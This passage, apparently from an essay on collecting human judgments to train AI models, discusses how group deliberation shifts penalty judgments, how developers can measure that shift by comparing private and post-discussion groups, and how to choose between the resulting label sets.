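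Balancing the arguments takes more than giving each side the same number of words. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the two sides in their debates so that neither benefited from speaking first, but arguing for severity is just as easy when speaking second. When the group is deciding an amount, the lenient side needs evidence that bears on the amount, such as what similar offenders paid or the damage an excessive fine would do. No experiment has yet shown that this kind of balance eliminates the shift.

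Whatever method developers choose, they can measure how much discussion moves the labels by having some groups judge a set of test items privately and others judge them after deliberating. If awards varied as much as they did in Phoenix, about 12 groups of each kind per item would usually be enough to detect a 4.4-fold shift, but a twofold shift would require more than 50 of each. Using the same groups before and after discussion should reduce these numbers. The items need to range from trivial to very serious, because a test with only mild items would have missed most of the shift in Phoenix.

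If the test reveals a large shift, the developer still has to decide which judgments to use. The developer can keep the judgments made with and without discussion, along with the reasons people gave, train one model on each set, and ask people who contributed to neither which model's answers they would accept. Their preferences could show whether the judgments made after discussion persuade people who took no part in it, though they would not settle what the right penalty is.
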